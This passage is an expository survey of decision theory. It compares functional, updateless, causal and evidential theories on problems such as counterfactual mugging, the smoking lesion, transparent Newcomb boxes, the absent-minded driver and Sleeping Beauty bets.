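The proof of self-endorsement takes the prior as given, but an agent's beliefs change over time. In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin, asks for $100 after tails, and would have paid $10,000 after heads. Paying is the better policy if the prior probability of heads is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose that before Omega arrives, a witness who is right 99.5% of the time tells the agent that the coin landed tails. The expected value of paying is $4,950 under the agent's beliefs before it met the witness and −$49.50 under its beliefs just afterwards. An agent using the policy version would endorse that version relative to either prior, but would pay under the first and refuse under the second.

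*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* asks why an agent that isn't already updateless should become so, given that acting updatelessly means doing something that looks bad by its current beliefs. One reason is that the agent can foresee such problems and commit now to act as it would have wished to. A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that an agent offered the chance today to become one that pays Omega tomorrow should accept on ordinary expected utility grounds, and concludes that reflective consistency requires an agent to be fully updateless.

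This reasoning sets the prior at the moment of the commitment. An agent that is "born into" the problem, as *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* puts it, had no earlier opportunity to commit, so the reasoning gives it no reason to pay. The result also depends on which decision theory the agent starts with. If Omega made its prediction before the agent became updateless, son of CDT refuses to pay, since its commitment can't have caused the prediction. Son of EDT may still pay, since its commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

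An agent might instead care about what happens in worlds other than its own, perhaps because it thinks they exist. It could then pay even if it was born into the problem, as long as it cared enough about a world where the coin landed heads. Or it might pay because it suspects that it is Omega's simulation, since paying could then bring the real agent $10,000. But Omega could simulate an agent with different goals. To predict an agent that wants paper clips, it might simulate one that reasons identically but wants staplers, and the simulated agent would have no reason to enrich the real one.

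The choice of prior matters less in problems where the agent benefits. In the transparent boxes with a reliable predictor, an agent with the one-boxing policy usually gets the million, while an agent that pays Omega after tails gets nothing back and relies entirely on the odds it once gave to heads. *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a related point about mathematical uncertainty, where the real prior is unclear. Updateless choices that are good however the chances shift are then easier to justify than choices that amount to a gamble.

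### Facts the agent has calculated

In logical counterfactual mugging, Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid in the even case. The agent calculates the digit and finds that it is even. There is then no possible world in which Omega pays out, whereas a coin could have landed the other way.

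*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* considers what the agent's creator would have wanted. Suppose a weak agent that can't calculate the digit is writing a strong agent that can. The weak agent gives each parity a probability of one half, so it assigns a value of $4,950 to a successor that pays and wants to write one. A strong agent that refuses to pay is not doing what its creator would have chosen, and the notes conclude that it is in some sense reflectively inconsistent.

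The creator doesn't want its successor to ignore the digit entirely. If someone offers an ordinary $100 bet at even odds on the digit's parity, an agent that calculates the digit wins $100, while one that guesses breaks even on average. The notes therefore suggest a "logical prior" that the agent inherits from a creator too weak to calculate the digit. The agent would use this prior to decide about the mugging but would still calculate the digit for the bet. One can picture this as a policy that takes the results of calculations as inputs, under which the agent pays Omega if the digit is even and bets on the correct parity.

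Neither version of FDT specifies whether to use such a prior. Both formulas keep the observation x out of the probabilities, but the agent may calculate the digit while comparing its policies instead of observing it. P then gives "even" a probability of 1, so W includes only the even case, where paying costs $100. An agent using the policy version can therefore fail to endorse that version, even though it never conditions on x, because the calculation changes P.

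One could freeze P at an earlier stage, but it is hard to say which. An agent needs mathematics to work out what its policies would lead to, so freezing P too early may make it choose badly. It may also accept absurd offers. Omega could ask for $100 because 6288 + 1048 is even, and say that it would have paid $10,000 if the sum had been odd. An agent using a prior from before it added the two numbers would pay. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* finds no compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts that an agent knew from the start. It allows that an agent may keep using the mathematical beliefs it had when it made its commitment. It also mentions that an agent could pay without caring about impossible worlds if it supposed that Omega bet on the opposite parity in some other possible world.

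*Naturalistic Logical Updates* describes earlier work on this choice of prior. Vladimir Slepnev argued in 2012 that logical probabilities should be updateless too, and Paul Christiano and others developed the idea into an algorithm called UDT 1.5 at a workshop in 2013. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* proposes a different prior for the same purpose, designed so that the agent will tend to endorse improvements in its own reasoning.

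It is also uncertain whether logical counterfactual mugging is a fair problem. Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different, and *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that the answer may depend on how the agent thinks and not on what it does. Suppose one agent calculates the digit in such an obscure way that Omega's supposition doesn't affect the calculation. In Omega's hypothetical, this agent still believes the true digit and pays or refuses as it would in reality. For another agent, the supposition changes what it believes about the digit, which may change whether it pays. Omega could then treat the two differently even if they always act alike. If that makes the problem unfair, it is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT is stable in fair problems. If the problem is fair, their claim holds only for an agent whose prior leaves the digit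 uncertain.

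## How the versions compare with causal and evidential decision theory

FDT, CDT and EDT recommend the same acts in most everyday decisions, and Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition under which they must. Suppose the agent observes nothing before choosing, and its act causes every correlation between that act and the rest of the model, except the correlation with its own output node. Then

E(V | Act = a) = E(V | do(Act = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = a))

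so the three theories rank the acts in the same way. The exception for the output node is harmless, because in such a model the output affects the payoff only through the act.

This condition, as stated, usually fails when the agent observes something before acting. For example, if someone takes an umbrella whenever it rains, her act is correlated with the rain but doesn't cause it. CDT and EDT still agree if the condition holds after conditioning on the rain. FDT agrees with them if, in addition, her response to rain affects neither the chance of rain nor what happens to her in dry weather. The choice between hummus and avocado sandwiches meets both requirements.

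### A predictor and a lesion

The condition fails when someone predicts the act, as in Newcomb's problem, or when the act and the payoff share a cause. The usual example of a shared cause is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get this cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

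To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that almost everyone with the lesion smokes and almost nobody else does. An EDT agent then values refraining at about $990,000 and smoking at about $11,000, the same figures as for one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so it refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking has no effect on the lesion and is worth an extra $1,000 either way. An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, as an EDT agent does, but here it also smokes, because the lesion does not depend on what its decision function returns.

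Yudkowsky and Soares support this combination by pointing out that the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. Before the predictor examines it, a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box if it could. But it would reject an offer to bind itself not to smoke, since that would not improve its chance of survival.

Some defenders of EDT argue that the agent can feel its own craving for cigarettes. Once it has conditioned on the craving, it learns nothing more about the lesion from choosing to smoke, so it has no reason to abstain. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one can build a version of EDT that smokes for this reason, but they point out that this version also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

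### Six theories

FDT differs from CDT both in what it counts as depending on the agent and in how it treats observations. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two differences, which gives six theories. Their graphs contain a node for the agent's policy as well as one for its act. The theories that update choose an act and condition on the observation, while the updateless ones choose a policy and condition on nothing they have seen. In the notation used so far, each theory maximizes one of these quantities:

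- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x), in a graph of physical causes
- Updating FDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x), in a graph that also has logical arrows
- Updateless EDT: E(V | Policy = π)
- Updateless CDT: E(V | do(Policy = π)), in a graph of physical causes
- FDT: E(V | do(Policy = π)), in a graph that also has logical arrows

The last entry is the policy version of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues know that the published equation sets a single output, and they treat FDT as choosing a whole policy for simplicity. They report the following choices:

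| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, on seeing B full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updating FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Agents following any of the three updateless theories take only box B when they see that it is full, while agents following any of the three updating theories take both boxes. An agent therefore doesn't need logical arrows to one-box in the transparent problem. The predictor examines the agent's policy, so an ordinary causal arrow runs from the policy to the prediction. When updateless CDT and FDT agents set their policy to "take only B if it is full, otherwise take both", they both calculate a 99% chance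 of a full box and an expected payoff of $990,010.

The theories divide differently in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Neither twin observes anything relevant before choosing, so updating makes no difference. Updateless CDT defects because, in the physical graph, the twins' policies are separate effects of their shared source code. Setting one policy cuts the arrow to it from the source code and leaves the other policy unchanged, so defecting gains $1,000. In the logical graph, the agent's policy determines the twin's, so cooperating is better. The evidential theories cooperate without an arrow between the policies, because one twin's choice is evidence about the other's.

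Updateless CDT's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. If she read the agent's current policy, setting the policy changes her prediction. But if she studied the agent's genes and childhood, which also shaped its policy, setting the policy cuts the causal links from them to the policy and leaves her prediction unchanged, so the agent would take both boxes. The same weakness makes updateless CDT vulnerable to retro blackmail, because the blackmailer works from a copy made before the agent's decision.

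### Where the functional and evidential theories differ

Updating FDT and EDT have the same entries throughout the table. Both pay in XOR blackmail unless the updating FDT agent conditions on the letter before setting its act, although MacDermott and colleagues expect the two to disagree. Reversing the arrow between policy and act, as they suggest for building a suitable graph, does not change the result, since the predictor would find a policy that matches the act.

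FDT and EDT give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. An updating FDT agent smokes because setting its act does not change the chance of a lesion, while an EDT agent without the craving defense refrains.

FDT and updateless EDT also have identical rows in the table, and both refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. MacDermott and colleagues know of disagreements only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined. They conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

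Replacing FDT with updateless EDT or updateless CDT would have a practical advantage, because people know how to collect the data those theories need. For EDT, one can observe similar agents in the same situation and record what they saw, what they did and how they fared. For CDT, one can run an experiment that assigns acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. The updateless versions need the same kinds of data about policies instead of acts. FDT requires knowing how the world would differ if an agent's source code compiled into a different policy everywhere, and nobody knows what experiment would show that.

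### A causal theory that chooses policies

FDT's logical arrows are hard to find, which gives causal decision theorists a reason to keep their own graphs and change only what the agent chooses. Barnett proposes such a theory, policy-based causal decision theory, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. He agrees with CDT that a decision should take account of causal dependence, but thinks CDT goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because it leaves out predictors and simulations, whose behavior reflects how the agent would act.

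The theory does not condition on certain observations. Barnett admits this is counterintuitive, but argues that an agent needs to do this to take proper account of predictors. He also argues that it is a virtue when the agent has to give others reliable assurances, such as the one the driver wants in Parfit's hitchhiker.

A causal theory of policies has to say what a policy is and when it exists, which Barnett discusses in part of his thesis. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if the policy is something in one twin's head after the twins have separated, setting it has no effect on the other twin, and the agent defects like the updateless CDT agent in the table. If the policy is the source code from which both twins were made, setting it changes both, and the agent cooperates. But an agent choosing now can't physically alter source code that someone copied yesterday. To treat the earlier code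 as the thing it sets, the agent must already assume that its present reasoning determines what that code does, which is close to FDT's idea of logical dependence.

### Decisions in sequence

An agent that makes several choices in a row can treat its later choices as fixed, as evidence or as effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work out the options for an agent that alternates between acting and observing. A hidden state s, such as an infection or the contents of a box, may influence both the agent's actions and what it observes. After a history h, the agent values an action a by adding the utility of its next observation e to the value of continuing from there:

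value(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | …) · [u(e) + value of continuing with the policy after h, a and e]

The agent has a fixed lifetime and works backward from the end, so it plans only what it will actually want to do when the time comes. The versions differ in what replaces the dots:

- Action-evidential: P(e | h, a). The agent conditions on its next action.
- Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π). It also conditions on following its policy π in all later steps.
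- Causal: P(e | h, do(a)). It sets its next action.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two evidential versions with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent that may meet a kitten can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as a sign that it is healthy, so it does not see the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws that conclusion only if it meets a kitten, so it prefers to see the doctor.

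In a variation that is simpler to calculate, half of all people have the parasite. It will make them ill tomorrow, a loss of 10 units of utility, unless they get treatment today, which loses 6. In a week everyone will meet a kitten, and petting it gains 1. Of those who had the parasite, 80% will pet the kitten, compared with 20% of the others. By then the agent will know whether it fell ill, so it has no reason not to pet the kitten and plans to do so.

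An action-evidential agent skips the treatment because going untreated has an expected cost of 5, which is less than the treatment's cost of 6. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on its plan to pet the kitten. That raises the probability of the parasite to 80% and the expected cost of going untreated to 8, so it pays for treatment. A causal agent skips the treatment because petting a kitten next week won't cause an infection today.

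Everitt and colleagues argue that a policy-evidential agent usually could not make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains. The agent considers only plans that it would carry out, and if it did rain, the strange action would rarely be the best one available.

There is only one causal version because planning to set later actions gives no evidence about the next observation. For every history, Everitt and colleagues prove that

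P(e | h, do(a)) = P(e | h, do(all actions from now on, as π prescribes))

The two papers mean different things by setting a policy, which is why this seems to conflict with the grid, where CDT and updateless CDT choose differently. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent sets a series of future acts while still conditioning on its history, and none of these acts affects a prediction made earlier. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the agent sets a policy node that the predictor has examined, and it does not condition on observations. Planning several steps ahead is therefore not enough to make an agent updateless.

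Whether the causal agent will pay to commit itself to one box depends on when the prediction is made. Before playing Newcomb's problem, the agent may pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. Under the contract, taking the second box would lose it $1,000 overall, so it would take only one. If the predictor hasn't yet examined the agent and is right 99% of the time, signing raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $690,000, so it signs. If the prediction has already been made, it declines. Both evidential agents decline in either case because they will take one box anyway.

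### An exact test for agreement with EDT

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a formalism in which we can state exactly when FDT's choice of policy agrees with EDT. For each policy π, it specifies the set of outcomes consistent with an agent following π, and a probability distribution K(π) over those outcomes. K(π) describes what would happen if the agent's policy were π. FDT chooses the policy whose distribution has the lowest expected loss.

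A problem is "formally causal" if every outcome consistent with two policies has the same probability under both. An outcome can be consistent with two policies when they differ only in what the agent would do in a situation that did not arise. The examples below apply this test to problems from earlier sections, assuming a 1% chance of termites in the blackmail case.

| Problem | Outcome consistent with both policies | Its probability under each policy | Formally causal? |
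|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | none | – | yes |
| Transparent boxes | B is empty and the agent takes both | 1% if it would take only B when full; 99% if it would take both | no |
| Counterfactual mugging | heads, and Omega pays | 50% if it would pay on tails; 0 if it would refuse | no |
| XOR blackmail | termites, but no letter | 1% if it would pay; 0 if it would refuse | no |

EDT agrees with FDT in the formally causal problem and disagrees in the other three. In each of those three, the agent's response in one situation changes the probability of an outcome in which it never has to make that response. An EDT agent has conditioned on being in that situation, so it ignores the change.

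The agreement depends on the formalism constructing the EDT agent's beliefs by averaging the distributions K(π) over the policies that the agent thinks it might follow. The agent's policy is then evidence only about things that FDT already treats as depending on it, so the formalism cannot include a lesion that influences the choice from outside. CDT needs a further condition for agreement, even in a formally causal problem. When a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem supposes that it has a different policy π, it holds the box's contents fixed at what its actual policy produced, so the resulting distribution is not K(π).

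Kosoy also defines a weaker property, "pseudocausal", which requires that an outcome never depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability 0. The transparent-box problem lacks this property if the predictor is perfect. An agent that would take both boxes if it saw a full one never sees a full one, because the predictor leaves the box empty in response to what the agent would do. EDT gives no answer here because it would have to condition on seeing a full box and taking both, which has probability 0. The problem becomes pseudocausal if there is any chance, however small, that the predictor fills the box by mistake. Kosoy considers the requirement natural because an agent that sees something it thought impossible should suspect that it is in a different problem.

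FDT is the standard in this comparison, but Kosoy doubts that anyone can define K(π) in general. Her own theory uses a less specific belief about the environment and comes to agree with FDT in pseudocausal problems once they are repeated often enough.

### Not knowing which instance one is

The grid suggests that a CDT agent must stop updating before it will leave $1,000 behind in the transparent boxes. But an agent that still updates can also leave the money if the predictor runs an exact simulation of it looking at a full box. As in Bomb, the agent then can't be sure whether it is real or simulated. Suppose the agent cares only about how much money the real agent gets.

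Suppose a causal decision theory agent sees that box B is full but cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If it expects to take only B, both the real and the simulated agent will see a full box, so it gives each possibility a probability of one half. Taking both boxes would gain $1,000 if it is real, but if it is simulated, the real agent would find B empty and get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. It therefore still takes only B. If it expects to take both boxes, the real agent will never see a full box, so the agent concludes that it is the simulation. It then does better to take only B, which causes the predictor to fill the real box. One-boxing is therefore the only stable choice, even though the agent updates on what it sees and considers only causal effects.

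The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging if Omega runs a simulation after heads to find out whether the agent would pay after tails. An agent asked for $100 thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, so it values paying at $4,950, as an updateless agent does.

Jessica Taylor proves a general result of this kind in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In a memoryless environment, the agent moves through a series of states and receives an observation in each. It remembers nothing earlier, so its policy can depend only on the current observation. SIA, the self-indication assumption from the Sleeping Beauty problem, here means that the agent's credence in being in a state is proportional to how often it expects to be there.

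For a given policy, let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility if the agent takes action a on one visit to s and otherwise follows the policy. After an observation o, a CDT agent with these credences prefers the action that maximizes

Σₛ F(s) · Q(s, a)

where the sum covers the states in which it would observe o. Now suppose the policy sometimes takes action a after o, and change it slightly, so that it takes action b instead with a small additional probability ε. To a first approximation, the policy's expected utility changes by

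ε · Σₛ F(s) · [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

If the policy was the best one by the prior, this change can't be positive, so the CDT agent must consider every action the policy uses to be a best one. An updating CDT agent that expects to follow the best policy therefore has no reason to depart from it.

### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a problem that shows the theorem at work. A driver passes two identical intersections on the way home and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. He can only choose a probability p of continuing, which applies at both intersections. Before he sets out, the expected utility is

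(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he follows this policy and reaches an intersection. On average he visits the first intersection once per trip and the second two thirds of a time, so his credences are 3/5 and 2/5. If he continues at the first, he will then exit with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His options are

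- exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

They are equal, so he is willing to keep choosing at random between them. (Both exceed 4/3 because these credences give extra weight to trips on which he gets past the first intersection.)

The theorem doesn't guarantee that every stable policy is good. If the payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for continuing past both, the driver should continue twice. But if he expects always to exit, he is certain that he is at the first intersection, and he calculates that continuing would lead him to take the second exit, for a payoff of 0. So he exits and gets 1. Wei Dai's original updateless theory and the published FDT equation avoid this mistake because in each, one output controls what the driver does at both intersections. A CDT agent holds its other choice fixed even when both choices respond to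 the same observation.

### Counting the evidence twice

It might seem best to combine these credences with the recognition that one output controls both choices. In the original problem, suppose the driver keeps his credences of 3/5 and 2/5 but supposes that a new value of p would apply wherever he makes the choice. He then maximizes

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. If he adopts that value, his expected utility before the trip is 1 instead of 4/3. The second intersection has counted twice, once in his credence that he is there and again in his estimate of what the policy does after he passes the first.

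Sleeping Beauty's bet shows the mistake with simpler numbers. She wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and each time she may stake some amount to win $1 if the coin landed tails. Calculating with the prior, she should accept any stake up to $2, which corresponds to odds of 2:1.

Her largest acceptable stake depends on her credence in tails when she wakes and on whether she treats her decision as settling one bet or both.

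| Credence in tails | Decision settles only the present bet (CDT) | Decision settles the bets at both awakenings (EDT or FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 × $1 ÷ 1/3 = **$2** | 2/3 × $2 ÷ 1/3 = **$4** |
| 1/2 | 1/2 × $1 ÷ 1/2 = **$1** | 1/2 × $2 ÷ 1/2 = **$2** |

A CDT agent reaches $2 by giving tails a credence of 2/3, which already reflects the extra awakening, and counting one bet. An EDT agent that counts both bets must use a credence of 1/2 to get the same result. If it uses 2/3, it counts the extra awakening twice, once in the credence and once in the winnings, so it accepts odds of 4:1. At a stake of $3, it loses an average of 50 cents per experiment. An updating FDT agent makes the same mistake if it uses 2/3.

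The published FDT equation gives the right odds because it never conditions on waking. The coin keeps its prior probability of 1/2, and the output node controls the bets at both awakenings. An EDT agent with a credence of 1/2 can do equally well in this problem. But Vincent Conitzer has shown that such an agent can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money when its two awakenings look different and it still treats its choice at one as evidence about its choice at the other.
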